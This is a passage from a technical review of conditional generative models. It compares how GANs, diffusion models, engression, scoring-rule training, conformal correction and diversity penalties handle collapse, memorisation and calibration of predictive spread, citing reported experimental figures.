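The distance for earnings fell to about 3,800 dollars, and for the cancer simulator it fell from 4.4 to 1.0 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for earnings was still 0.48, so the match was still poor. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the term for neighbouring conditions, the distance for earnings rose to about 13,600 dollars, as bad as the GAN's, but the samples were now spread almost evenly over the whole range. The model lacked information about where the outcomes lie, which more spread would not have supplied. For the cancer simulator, whose conditions are evenly distributed, removing the term raised the distance only to 1.1 years.

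### Two recent comparisons of samplers

Adversarial training does not always lead to collapse. Chin and colleagues compared GCDS with a conditional diffusion model and three methods that estimate the distribution directly, on data from ten simulated models with 5,000 training pairs each. The GCDS generator had one hidden layer of 50 units. In the simplest simulated model, where the true standard deviation is 1 at every condition, the generator's mean squared error in the standard deviation was 0.005, compared with 1 for a fully collapsed generator.

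The diffusion model still had a smaller Wasserstein distance to the true distribution in nine of the ten models, often because of the predicted mean rather than the spread. When Chin and colleagues added six irrelevant covariates to the simplest model, GCDS's error in the mean rose from 0.046 to 0.119, while its error in the standard deviation hardly changed. With and without these covariates, GCDS estimated the standard deviation slightly more accurately than the diffusion model did. Chin and colleagues attribute the diffusion model's advantage mainly to more stable training, since it minimises a squared error and has no critic. Together with the results for deep-GCDS, this suggests that a small network and plenty of data can prevent collapse without any penalty, though with some loss of accuracy elsewhere.

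One of the ten simulation models led to over-dispersion instead. Its outcome is $\exp(\sin(20X+\varepsilon))$, where $X$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are standard Gaussians, so the conditional mean rises and falls rapidly as $X$ changes. GCDS, the diffusion model and a third neural network all estimated the conditional mean with a mean squared error of about 0.24. That is also the variance of the true conditional mean across conditions, so they did no better than if they had ignored $X$. A generator that ignores $X$ does best by returning the pooled distribution of all outcomes, which is wider than the typical conditional distribution, so a variance penalty would make the over-dispersion worse. A method based on random forests reduced the error to 0.11.

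Franco and Tedesco (2025), in *Nonparametric estimation of conditional probability distributions using a generative approach*, train a generator without a critic or a spread term. They place a narrow bump of probability around each sample and maximise the resulting density at the observed output. The width $\varepsilon$ of the bumps can be adjusted in training. This loss also allows memorisation, because for a fixed $\varepsilon$ the density is highest when every sample equals the observed output. They set aside a tenth of the training data and keep the version of the network that performs best on that tenth.

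With a single covariate, the method worked well even on 250 observations, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.080 to the true distribution, compared with 0.125 for a standard kernel method. Results on real data varied widely. Franco and Tedesco measured the negative log-likelihood of held-out observations, for which lower is better, on datasets that included the motor and fish data used to test PGQR. Their generator was the best of eleven methods on the motor data, scoring $-4.48$ against $-3.59$ for the second-best method, and the worst on the fish data, scoring 2.13 against 1.23 for the best method.

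It was also last by a clear margin on the two smallest datasets, which have 107 and 103 observations. Under-dispersion is a plausible cause, because the log-likelihood is very low when a narrow distribution misses the observation, but a poor estimate of the mean is also plausible. The comparison does not include coverage, which would help to distinguish the two. It also has no GANs or penalised generators, so it does not show how PGQR ranks against newer samplers.

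Several other proposals act on the condition, the mean or the training procedure instead of the spread. *Penalized Generative Variable Selection* (Wang, Huang and Ma, 2024) penalises the weights that connect each covariate to the generator of a conditional Wasserstein GAN, so that irrelevant covariates drop out. It then trains a second GAN on the remaining covariates, using a separate part of the data. With fewer covariates, close neighbours are more common and individual training pairs are harder to memorise. PGQR still struggles with many covariates, so its paper lists variable selection as future work.

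*Wasserstein Generative Regression* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds the squared error of the mean of several samples to a Wasserstein GAN's loss. This addresses misplaced intervals such as those of WGCS, but the added term also favours slightly too little variance unless many samples are averaged. To avoid unstable training, *One-shot Conditional Sampling* (2025) directly minimises a kernel-based discrepancy instead of training a generator against a critic.

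### Widening the intervals afterwards

A user who needs only prediction intervals can correct them after training without changing the generator. Conformal prediction does this with a calibration set of held-out pairs. Each pair gets a score that measures how badly the observation fits the generator's samples, such as the distance from the observation to the nearest sample. With 99 calibration pairs and a target coverage of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new condition contains every value whose score does not exceed this threshold.

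The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is at or below the threshold with a probability of 90%. This requires no assumption about the generator and holds even if the generator has collapsed completely.

*Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two conformal prediction methods for conditional generators. The older method, PCP, scores an output by its distance to the nearest sample. Its prediction set consists of equal-sized balls around the samples, or intervals if the output is a single number. Isolated samples make this set larger than necessary, and with 30 samples it can have up to 30 separate pieces. The newer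 method, CP4Gen, groups the samples into clusters and fits a Gaussian to each. It bases the score on the density of the best-fitting Gaussian, so the prediction set is a union of a few ellipsoids.

Both versions covered close to the intended 90% on all datasets, which included nine public tables with a single output. CP4Gen generally gave smaller sets, with more than 90% fewer pieces on most datasets. Its advantage was greater for correlated outputs. Its sets were 14% smaller than PCP's for rainfall in Miami and Key West, and 6% smaller for the average rainfall of the two hemispheres.

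The quality of a corrected interval still depends on the generator, because conformal prediction can correct a general lack of spread but cannot recover differences in spread that the generator did not learn. Take the earlier example of calm and stormy days, with true standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, and a collapsed generator that returns the correct mean. Its samples for each day are identical, so PCP produces an interval of the same width for every day, and this width has to be 4.9 for 95% coverage overall. These intervals contain practically every outcome on calm days and 90% on stormy ones. The correct widths are 2.0 for calm days and 5.9 for stormy ones. If the generator had instead produced half the correct standard deviation on both kinds of day, a score that divides the error by the samples' standard deviation would have restored both intervals exactly.

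Yang and colleagues point out that the conformal guarantee holds only on average over conditions. It can also fail when new cases differ systematically from the calibration set. PGQR's tuning has the same weaknesses and no guarantee. PGQR may still have an advantage because its penalty acts during training, when it can affect where the samples lie and how their spread varies between conditions. A fair test would apply the same conformal correction to generators trained with and without the penalty and compare the widths, but none of these studies did this.

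Conformal prediction also leaves the samples unchanged. This may not matter when predicting a single number, since the interval is often the end product. But a flood model needs complete rainfall maps, and a collapsed generator would still give it nearly identical ones. In their climate example, Yang and colleagues reduced a global grid of 96 by 192 rainfall values to between two and four numbers before constructing prediction sets. PGQR cannot produce varied maps either, because it relies on ordering possible outcomes from lowest to highest, and maps have no such order. Engression, which trains a generator with the energy score, does not need outcomes to be ordered.

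## Experiments with generators trained by a scoring rule

The energy score already rewards spread, and the correct weight for that reward is known in advance, so a generator trained on it may need neither a critic nor an added penalty. Each training step takes a batch of pairs, draws at least two noise values per condition, and computes the score from the resulting samples and the one observed output. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the score with respect to the network's weights, and the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score.

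For two samples $y_1$ and $y_2$ and an observation $y$, the gradient with respect to the first sample is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{y_1-y}{\|y_1-y\|}-\frac{y_1-y_2}{\|y_1-y_2\|}\right).$$

A gradient descent step moves $y_1$ towards the observation and away from $y_2$, with equal force at any distance. If the output is a single number and the samples lie on either side of the observation, the two forces cancel. If both samples lie above it, the nearer one moves down and the farther one stays. Samples that coincide away from the observation therefore tend to separate once they differ slightly, so the energy score counteracts collapse to an average, but it does not prevent memorisation.

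### Chaotic systems and coarse weather maps

*Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues, 2021) compared scoring-rule training with GANs on two simulated chaotic systems and on real weather data. The simulated systems were Lorenz63, with one of its three variables observed, and Lorenz96, with eight variables observed and a second set hidden. For both, the networks forecast the next time step from the previous ten. The weather data were daily maps of geopotential at 500 hPa, roughly the height of that pressure level, on a grid of 32 by 64 cells. The networks forecast each map from the one three days earlier.

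Besides the energy score, the experiments tested the kernel score, which replaces distance with a measure of similarity that decreases as points move apart, and the sum of the two scores. They used ten samples per condition, although three worked as well. The baselines were the original GAN and a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty.

The GANs had the advantage of more tuning. On the chaotic systems, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried six learning rates for each score, but 392 settings for the original GAN and 1,568 for the Wasserstein GAN. They could choose among the six learning rates by the score on validation data. They could not use a GAN's loss in this way because it depends on the current state of the critic, so they selected GANs for accuracy, calibration or a compromise between the two.

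The table gives the calibration error, averaged over the output's components, with $R^2$ in brackets. The calibration error is the gap between the stated probability of an interval and the share of observations inside it. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the mean forecast explains, and it is negative if the forecast is worse than a constant.

| Training | Lorenz63 | Lorenz96 | Weather maps |
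|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.04 (1.00) | 0.02 (0.99) | 0.09 (0.50) |
| Kernel score | 0.09 (1.00) | 0.22 (0.99) | 0.08 (0.51) |
| Sum of both scores | 0.10 (1.00) | 0.01 (0.99) | 0.08 (0.52) |
| GAN selected for accuracy | 0.48 (0.97) | 0.46 (0.97) | 0.48 (0.14) |
| GAN selected for calibration | 0.09 (−1.12) | 0.27 (0.45) | 0.31 (−2.80) |
| Wasserstein GAN selected for accuracy | 0.47 (0.94) | 0.41 (0.97) | 0.10 (0.43) |
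| Wasserstein GAN selected for calibration | 0.03 (0.44) | 0.06 (0.72) | 0.10 (0.43) |

The prediction intervals of a forecast with no spread have zero width and contain no observations, so the gap between nominal and actual coverage averages 0.5 over all levels from 0 to 1. The GANs selected for accuracy had calibration errors close to this value, so they had probably collapsed almost completely. Generators trained with the energy score had good accuracy and a small calibration error on both chaotic systems, which no GAN setting achieved.

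Lack of spread didn't explain every failure in the comparison. In the compromise settings, the GANs' 99% intervals on the chaotic systems were wider than those of the generators trained on scores but contained the truth less often, so many were in the wrong place. Training with a scoring rule didn't guarantee good calibration. On Lorenz96, the generator trained with the kernel score had a calibration error of 0.22, which was larger than the Wasserstein GAN's error in two of that GAN's three settings. On the weather maps, adding a score for differences between pairs of grid cells to the kernel score raised the error from 0.08 to 0.17, while the Wasserstein GAN's error was 0.10.

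Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that training without a critic easily avoids mode collapse. Their argument concerns the instability of adversarial training, and the experiments support it. They limited memorisation, a separate problem, by stopping training when the validation score stopped improving. The experiments therefore show that a scoring rule with early stopping can work, but not that the rule alone would have preserved the spread of the generated samples. Pacchiardi and colleagues also prove that training on one long time series recovers the right solution as the series grows, if the process is stable over time and the influence of its past gradually fades, though they concede that these assumptions are hard to verify.

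### Engression on simulated and real data

Shen and Meinshausen prove that minimising engression's expected loss gives the correct conditional distribution for essentially every condition in the training range, provided that some network in the chosen class can represent that distribution. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and does not cover a network that can memorise a finite training set.

The engression experiments mostly test predictions beyond the training range. In the simulations, the outcome is $g(X+\eta)$, so the noise $\eta$ is added before the unknown function $g$ is applied. With $X$ below 2 and noise mostly within $\pm2$, the training outcomes contain information about $g$ up to about 4. A generator that ignored its noise could not use this information. In all four simulated settings, engression followed the true median closely up to about 4, while networks trained on squared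 or absolute error diverged from it soon after 2. Within the training range, engression's samples looked the same as real data.

Shen and Meinshausen then ran 590 prediction tasks on real data, each with one predictor and with test points outside the training range. With tuning by cross-validation, engression's squared error exceeded the best method's by more than 10% in 28% of tasks, compared with 56% for a network trained on squared error. Squared error here measures the accuracy of the predicted mean, so these results are weak evidence about spread.

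The direct evidence on spread comes from 95% intervals on three datasets. Engression's intervals contained about 95% of the training points, but this can't rule out memorisation, because an interval that has shrunk around an observed output still contains it. Engression's coverage remained good on test points beyond the training range, where coverage for linear regression, linear quantile regression and quantile forests fell well below 95%. This is a demanding test of extrapolation, but it tests memorisation only weakly if the datasets, like the 590 tasks, have few predictors and close neighbours for each training condition.

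### What the error bounds require

Recent theory replaces the assumption of unlimited data with bounds for finite samples. Huang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Engression and Reverse Markov Engression*, measure the error by the energy distance $\mathcal D$ between the generated and true conditional distributions, defined here as the square root of twice the excess energy score. Averaged over training sets and new conditions, it satisfies

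$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal D\le C\,n^{-\beta/(2(p+d+2\beta))}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of training pairs, $p$ the number of covariates, $d$ the number of noise components and $\beta$ the smoothness of the true generator. The constant $C$ does not depend on $n$, but the theorem does not give its value. The covariates and outputs must be bounded, and the fitted network must be the exact minimiser of the training loss.

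The bound falls slowly when there are many covariates. With one covariate, one noise component and a true generator of smoothness $\beta=1$, halving the bound takes 256 times as much data. With 20 covariates, halving it takes about 70 trillion times as much data, or 23,000 times as much if the true generator is much smoother ($\beta=4$). Huang and colleagues acknowledge this curse of dimensionality and suggest methods that exploit simpler structure in the data.

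The theorem indirectly rules out collapse in the limit. If the true distribution is $N(0,1)$, any generator that returns a single point has an energy distance of at least 0.68 from it. The theorem's bound eventually falls below this value, so the fitted generator must have some spread for most new conditions. It could still reproduce the observed outputs at the training conditions, because these make up a negligible share of all conditions.

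This guarantee gives little protection at realistic sample sizes. The theorem requires a network whose width grows with $3^{p+d}$. With a single output and $\beta=1$, the formula gives at least 3,000 units per layer for one covariate and more than three trillion for 20. A network of that size could memorise any dataset a researcher is likely to have, and the guarantee only takes effect once the dataset is too large for the network to memorise.

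Chen and colleagues' bound on the error also depends on how flexible the network is. One part of the bound increases with the covering number, which is the number of networks needed to come within a given distance of every network in the class. The same part decreases with $\sqrt{mn}$, where $m$ is the number of noise samples per pair. Drawing more noise samples can therefore make the training loss less random, but it cannot add the outcomes missing from the data for each condition.

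### Binary, categorical and mixed outcomes

Ordinary engression produces continuous values, so it can't generate a diagnosis or the presence of a species. Shen, Guo and Bach (2026), in *Generalized Engression Models*, pass the network's output through a fixed function $h$:

$$Y=h\big(g(X,\varepsilon)+\sigma(X)\,\eta\big).$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, $h$ returns the sign of its input. A small change in the network usually leaves this sign unchanged, so the gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere. The extra Gaussian noise $\eta$ solves this problem by making the probability of each sign change smoothly with $g$. Training uses two samples per observation and stops at the number of steps that gives the best energy score on held-out data.

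One test used the presence or absence of 242 plant and lichen species on 1,200 plots in northern Norway. Half the plots were used for training, and the models were conditioned on four principal components (weighted combinations) of six environmental variables. Shen and colleagues examined the number of species on each plot. Given the environment, the variance of this number is about nine times what it would be if species occurred independently. A model that draws species independently therefore has a standard deviation about a third of the true one, and its central 50% interval should cover roughly 18% of plots. The ten models of this kind covered about a fifth.

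The 50% intervals of generalised engression missed their target by an average of 3.9 percentage points, or 3.1 after mixing five networks trained from different random starts. A classifier chain, which predicts each species from the environment and the species before it, missed by slightly less, 2.1 points, but was less accurate by the CRPS. These errors have no sign, so they do not show whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide. Generalised engression did well on the total, but several rivals better captured associations between pairs of common species.

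Shen and colleagues found clearer evidence of missing spread in a health survey of 27,983 adults. Although their model had a lower (better) energy score than all three rivals on each of 20 random splits of the data, it did not reproduce the long upper tail of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, among people with diagnosed diabetes, where high values matter most. A forest that resamples observed patients did reproduce this tail.

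### Language models that predict numbers

A language model asked for a number can give a different answer each time, so its repeated answers also form a predictive distribution. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict the running time or memory use of code and three properties of molecules. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to one question, each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

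If the target is 5, a squared-error reward gives the answers 3, 4 and 8 rewards of $-4$, $-1$ and $-9$. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, so 3 and 4 become more likely and 8 less likely. As with other squared-error losses, any variation among the answers lowers the expected reward, even when the true outcome is uncertain.

Park and colleagues instead score all the answers together with the CRPS. Each answer's reward is the amount by which the score would worsen without it. In the same example, 4 and 8 each get a reward of 0.36, and 3 gets 0.11. The answer 8 is farthest from the target, but it gets a large reward because it is the only answer above the target.

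Averaged over the five datasets, the coverage of 90% intervals missed 90% by 42 percentage points with the squared-error reward, 15 with supervised training on the digits of the target, and 3 with the distribution-aware reward. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so the first two figures must reflect intervals that contained too few targets. An error of 42 points corresponds to coverage of about 48%.

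These figures were measured after a recalibration step that adjusted the variance of every method's predictions, so the remaining error of 0.42 is surprisingly large. One possible reason is that the squared-error model often gave the same answer every time, and rescaling cannot widen an interval of zero width. Because of the recalibration, we also can't tell from the 0.03 whether the distribution-aware reward produced enough spread by itself.

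Park and colleagues also recorded, during training on running times, how often the target lay between the smallest and largest of the model's 12 answers. This share was 37.7% with squared error and 53.6% with the distribution-aware reward. It would be about 85% if the answers and the target came from the same distribution, so the answers must still have been too alike, off-centre or both.

Part of the shortfall comes from the reward, which uses the plain CRPS estimator. In the Gaussian example, minimising this estimator with 12 samples gives a standard deviation 15% too small, and nominal 90% intervals cover 84% of outcomes. Park and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that the reward is not meant to preserve uncertainty once training is complete. They trained for at most 300 steps, penalised large departures from the initial model and kept the version that did best on validation data,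 all of which limit collapse.

The study also makes a rare comparison between its CRPS-based reward and a squared-error reward with an added variance term. For lipophilicity, a molecular property, adding the variance term reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.822 to 0.807, while the CRPS-based reward reached 0.776. For running times, the variance term changed the rank correlation from 0.60 to 0.59, while the CRPS-based reward reached 0.66. The CRPS-based reward was more accurate on both tasks, but these measures do not show which method had the better spread, and a different weight on the variance term might have changed the result.

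### Fine detail and the multi-step version

Scoring rules are harder to apply to images because differences between pixel values don't reliably show whether two images look alike. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a fixed kernel can therefore distinguish images poorly. One remedy is to learn a transformation that makes the generated and real images as different as possible before scoring them, but this reintroduces a form of critic and the instability that comes with it.

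The energy score penalizes missing detail only weakly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the uncertainty in an image is spread over very many directions and fine texture accounts for 5% of the total variance. A generator that omits the texture but is otherwise correct has an expected energy score only about 0.02% above the best possible. The correct distribution still has the lowest score, but such a small difference can easily be masked by the randomness of training. A critic, by contrast, can learn to detect missing texture specifically.

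Scoring small patches gives local structure more weight. On the weather maps, Pacchiardi and colleagues added scores for patches of 8 by 8 cells to the energy score of the whole map, which lowered the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.055 and slightly improved $R^2$. This is weak evidence about sharpness, because geopotential at 500 hPa varies smoothly and has little fine detail to lose.

Huang and colleagues note that generating a complex output in one step often gives overly smooth results and unrealistic samples in rare regions. Reverse Markov engression, which Shen, Meinshausen and Zhang introduced in 2025, generates the output in several steps. A forward process simplifies each training output step by step, for instance by adding noise or reducing an image's resolution, and a separate generator, trained with the energy score, learns to reverse each step. Sampling starts from the simplified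 distribution and applies these generators in turn, so each has to add only part of the detail. The method therefore loses one advantage of ordinary engression, which needs only a single pass through one network.

Dividing the task into steps does not remove the risk of memorisation. For a training condition $x_i$, the final step still has $y_i$ as its only target, so a sufficiently flexible chain can output $y_i$ whatever its starting noise. The error bound for the multi-step version is too weak to be useful for images, because its exponent also depends on the number of output components. For a grey-scale image of 32 by 32 pixels and $\beta=1$, halving the bound would require more than $2^{2000}$ times as much data.

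## Experiments on diversity in image translation

Researchers added some of the earliest variance penalties to image translation networks, which turn one kind of picture into another, such as a street map into an aerial photograph. Most of these networks are GANs, because training against a critic favors sharp detail that pixel-by-pixel losses tend to blur.

### From ignored noise to recoverable noise

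Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, introduced pix2pix, which combines an adversarial loss with absolute error. In early experiments they gave the generator Gaussian noise, but the generator learned to ignore it. They then used dropout, which switches off random units in the network, and kept it on when generating images. The outputs still varied only slightly, and they left the problem open. The absolute error term suppresses variance, and the training data did little to counteract this. The facade dataset, for instance, had 400 training pairs, with only one photograph for each layout.

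Yang, Liu and Cai (2017) proposed an early penalty in *On the Diversity of Realistic Image Synthesis*. For each layout, they generated one image with zero noise and one with random noise, and penalised the generator wherever the two differed by less than a bound. They added the bound because the images could otherwise drift far from the real photograph. The bound, which they set by hand to 0.3 for every kind of region, also determines how much the images vary.

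BicycleGAN, from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation*, instead makes the noise recoverable from the output. Its training has two parts:

- An encoder compresses the real output into eight numbers, and the generator has to rebuild the output from these numbers and the input. A further term keeps the numbers close to a standard Gaussian, so that random noise can replace them later.
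- The generator receives random noise, and the encoder has to recover that noise from the generated image. If the generator ignores its noise, the encoder cannot do this and the loss is high.

Zhu and colleagues measured diversity as the average LPIPS distance between pairs of samples for the same input. LPIPS compares two images using the features of a pretrained network, weighted to match human judgements of similarity. When translating maps into aerial photographs, pix2pix with noise scored 0.013 and BicycleGAN scored 0.110. People mistook BicycleGAN's images for real ones in 34% of trials, compared with 28% for pix2pix with noise. A variant without the Gaussian term scored 0.204 but fooled people in only 14% of trials. Zhu and colleagues warn that a high diversity score can come from unnatural images.

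Noise can be recoverable from an image without visibly changing it. For example, if $G(x,z)=\mu(x)+0.001z$, an encoder can recover $z$ exactly from images that look identical. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues trained the generator and encoder jointly on the recovery loss, the two networks encoded the noise imperceptibly in the image without learning meaningful variation. They therefore used this loss to update only the generator.

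### The two ratio penalties

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, removed the encoder and rewarded variation directly. Each training step draws two noise vectors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, for the same input. If the resulting images are $y_1$ and $y_2$, the reward is

$$R=\mathbb E\,\min\left(\tau,\;\frac{\|y_1-y_2\|}{\|z_1-z_2\|}\right).$$

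The generator minimises the adversarial loss plus $\beta$ times the reconstruction loss minus $\lambda R$. The cap $\tau$ keeps the reward numerically stable. If the network's outputs are already bounded, as pixel values often are, Yang and colleagues drop the cap and control the penalty through $\lambda$ alone.

The mode-seeking penalty in *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses the same ratio without a cap, and both distances are sums of absolute differences.

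For a single-number output $G(x,z)=\mu+sz$ with one noise component, the ratio is $s$ for every pair of noise values, so both penalties reward a larger standard deviation. A generator that has memorised its training outputs therefore either stays collapsed or widens regardless of the true spread, as with the standard-deviation term added to the CRPS. If the critic is ignored, the switch from collapse to widening occurs at $\lambda=0.80\beta$, and the widening stops only at the cap or, if there is no cap, at the limits of the pixel range.

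The ratio penalties are also closely related to the CRPS. With eight Gaussian noise components, the distance between two noise vectors is typically within about 25% of its average, $c$. If we treat this distance as constant, absolute error with weight $\beta$ and a pixel-distance penalty with weight $\lambda=\beta c/2$ add up to $\beta$ times the CRPS, summed over pixels. The loss would then be a proper scoring rule for each pixel plus a critic term, although neither paper derived its weight this way.

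### Results for the diversity-sensitive penalty

Yang and colleagues added their penalty to several existing networks. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), with LPIPS diversity in brackets. FID compares the features of generated and real images, pooled over all inputs, and lower values are better.

| Task | GAN without the penalty | BicycleGAN | GAN with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
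| Layouts to facades | 85.1 (0.01) | 63.0 (0.15) | 57.2 (0.18) |
| Maps to aerial photographs | 90.1 (0.02) | 55.5 (0.11) | 49.9 (0.13) |
| Outlines to photographs | 31.8 (0.02) | 20.3 (0.11) | 23.1 (0.12) |
| Layouts to street scenes, 1024 × 512 pixels | 48.9 (0.00) | 89.4 (0.16) | 28.8 (0.12) |

Human judges had no clear preference among the methods on the first three tasks, all of which used $\lambda=8$. The penalised network also degraded less than BicycleGAN with longer noise vectors. Increasing the vector's length from 8 to 256 raised BicycleGAN's FID on facades from 63 to 111, but the penalised network's only from 57 to 61.

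Too large a weight ruined the images. At $\lambda=20$ on facades, LPIPS rose slightly to 0.20 while FID jumped to 191.

One of their tests is unconditional and uses a known distribution of eight small Gaussians arranged in a ring. Without the penalty, the GAN put most of its samples around one point. Adding the penalty made the samples reach all eight Gaussians, but 19% of them lay more than three standard deviations from the nearest centre, compared with about 1% for the true distribution. Some of these stray samples may lie on the path between two Gaussians, since a continuous generator can't jump from one to the next.

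In video prediction, generated samples can be compared with what really happened. Yang and colleagues generated 100 continuations of each test clip and recorded the mean squared error of the one closest to the real continuation. The penalty lowered this error from 0.022 to 0.018 for clips of a robot arm and from 0.0050 to 0.0038 for clips of people moving, so some of the added variation brought samples closer to the real outcome. But the spread that minimizes the closest-sample error can differ from the true spread. For a single Gaussian number and very many samples, the error is lowest when the samples have √3 (about 1.7) times the true standard deviation. For an outcome with 100 independent Gaussian components and 100 samples, it is lowest at about a quarter of the true standard deviation.

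### Results for the mode-seeking penalty

Mao and colleagues tested their penalty on models conditioned on class labels, images and text. Their baselines included pix2pix, DRIT (which learns from unpaired images) and StackGAN++ (which generates images from text).

| Task and baseline | FID without the penalty | FID with it | LPIPS without the penalty | LPIPS with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layouts to facades, pix2pix | 139.2 | 92.8 | 0.0003 | 0.189 |
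| Summer to winter, DRIT | 57.2 | 51.9 | 0.115 | 0.147 |
| Cats to dogs, DRIT | 22.7 | 16.0 | 0.245 | 0.280 |
| Dogs to cats, DRIT | 62.9 | 29.6 | 0.102 | 0.214 |
| Fixed text codes to birds, StackGAN++ | 27.1 | 27.9 | 0.156 | 0.207 |

On facades, BicycleGAN reached an FID of 98.9 and an LPIPS of 0.141. Each training step took 0.19 seconds, compared with 0.12 for pix2pix with or without the penalty. *DRIT++* (Lee, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) later included the penalty in its method for unpaired images.

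Mao and colleagues used a weight of 1 for all tasks, after varying it on facades:

| Weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 135.0 | 126.3 | 88.4 | 92.5 | 338.5 |
| LPIPS | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.093 | 0.189 | 0.139 |

At a weight of 3, training became unstable and even diversity fell. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 doubled diversity but hardly changed FID, so FID is of little use for judging which of these two weights brings diversity closer to its true level.

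The two papers reached different conclusions about how to measure the distance between images. When Yang and colleagues filled in the missing centre of a face using a penalty on pixel distance, the results varied mostly in overall skin colour, with an LPIPS of 0.01. When the penalty used distance between the critic's features instead, the results varied in expression and identity, with an LPIPS of 0.05. On facades, Mao and colleagues found pixel distance better, with an LPIPS of 0.189 against 0.057 for critic features. Part of the difference may come from scale, because the same penalty weight can be strong for one distance and weak for another.

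### Matching an estimated mean and variance

Instead of adding a reward for variety, one can remove the loss that suppresses it. Lee and colleagues, whose analysis of the conflict between reconstruction and adversarial losses appeared in the same year, replaced the reconstruction loss with one on the mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ of $K$ samples:

$$\frac{(y-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\tilde\sigma^2.$$

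This is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, apart from a constant. With unlimited data and many samples, it is lowest at the true mean and variance for each condition, so it does have a target for the spread. The target shifts when there are few samples. In the Gaussian example, the best variance with $K$ samples is $(K-1)/(K-3)$ times the true one, which makes the standard deviation 11% too large with 12 samples and 5% too large with 24.

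Memorisation is a more serious problem, because with a single training output per condition, the loss falls without limit as the samples close in on that output. Lee and colleagues also proposed a "proxy" version that reduces this risk. They train a separate network to predict the mean and variance, freeze the version that does best on validation data, and then train the generator to match its predictions. The proxy version was also more stable than the direct one, which never worked for filling in missing image regions and often diverged in super-resolution with 12 samples.

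They tested eight variants on street scenes, using LPIPS to measure diversity and human judges to score realism, where 1 means indistinguishable from real photographs. Pix2pix with noise scored 0.004 for diversity and 0.22 for realism, while BicycleGAN scored 0.191 for diversity and 0.16 for realism. The proxy version that matched both mean and variance scored 0.388 and 0.44. Matching the mean alone gave 0.519 and 0.49, so the variance target did not produce the variety. The critic can produce variety once the reconstruction loss no longer acts on individual samples.

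The proxy version raised diversity from about 0.005 to between 0.05 and 0.06 in both super-resolution and face inpainting. Realism fell from 0.60 to 0.52 in super-resolution and rose from 0.28 to 0.33 in face inpainting.

### Diversity scores without a correct value

The correct LPIPS diversity for an input is the average distance between two real outputs that could both belong to it. These datasets contain only one real output per input, so the correct value is unknown. Zhu and colleagues use the average distance between random pairs of real aerial photographs, 0.262 in their data, as an upper limit. A faithful generator should score below this limit because samples for one map share its roads and buildings.

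Given this limit, Lee and colleagues' highest score, 0.519 for a single street layout, looks suspicious. It is 93% of the 0.559 they measured between random street photographs. A layout fixes the positions of the road, cars and buildings, so real photographs of one layout should resemble each other much more than random scenes do. The generator may well have been over-dispersed, even though a high score is interpreted as success.

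FID and similar measures cannot show whether a generator's outputs vary correctly for each input, because they pool images over inputs. Mao and colleagues computed FID on facades from 50 samples for each of 100 inputs. A collapsed generator supplies only 100 distinct images to this pool, so adding almost any plausible variation can lower FID, even if the original images were realistic. They acknowledge that diversity alone does not establish a match with real data, and they also sorted real and generated images into 20 groups. The share of generated images in a group differed significantly from the share of real images in an average of 14.4 groups for pix2pix and 12.4 with the penalty. Some of these differences could arise even for a perfect generator, because the 5,000 generated images come from only 100 inputs.

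LPIPS diversity and interval coverage can disagree in several ways. Let the true distribution be $N(0,1)$, with the mean distance between samples as a stand-in for LPIPS:

- Samples from $N(0,4)$ have twice the correct diversity. Their 95% intervals cover practically every outcome, so coverage reveals that they are too wide, while the diversity score simply improves.
- Samples from $N(4,4)$ have the same diversity score, but their intervals cover only 47% of outcomes because they are in the wrong place.

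Conversely, samples on real images can cover the true pixel values well and still have an LPIPS near zero if the only uncertainty is a slight change in brightness. For a doctor reading a scan, such a change could matter more than a varied background.

Dispersion could have been partly checked even with one real output per input. If a generator is correct, the average LPIPS distance from a sample to the real output equals the average distance between two samples. In the Gaussian example with the right mean, these distances are proportional to $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ and $\sqrt2\,s$, so the second is larger exactly when the generator is over-dispersed ($s>1$). A biased mean increases only the first distance, so it could hide over-dispersion. The diversity comparisons in these papers use only the distance between samples.

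### Distilled and one-step generators

Most current image generators are diffusion or flow models, which need many steps per image. Distillation trains a student network to imitate one of these models, the teacher, in one to four steps. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) reported that distillation often reduces diversity. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found surprisingly little variation between images for the same prompt in two fast models, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell.

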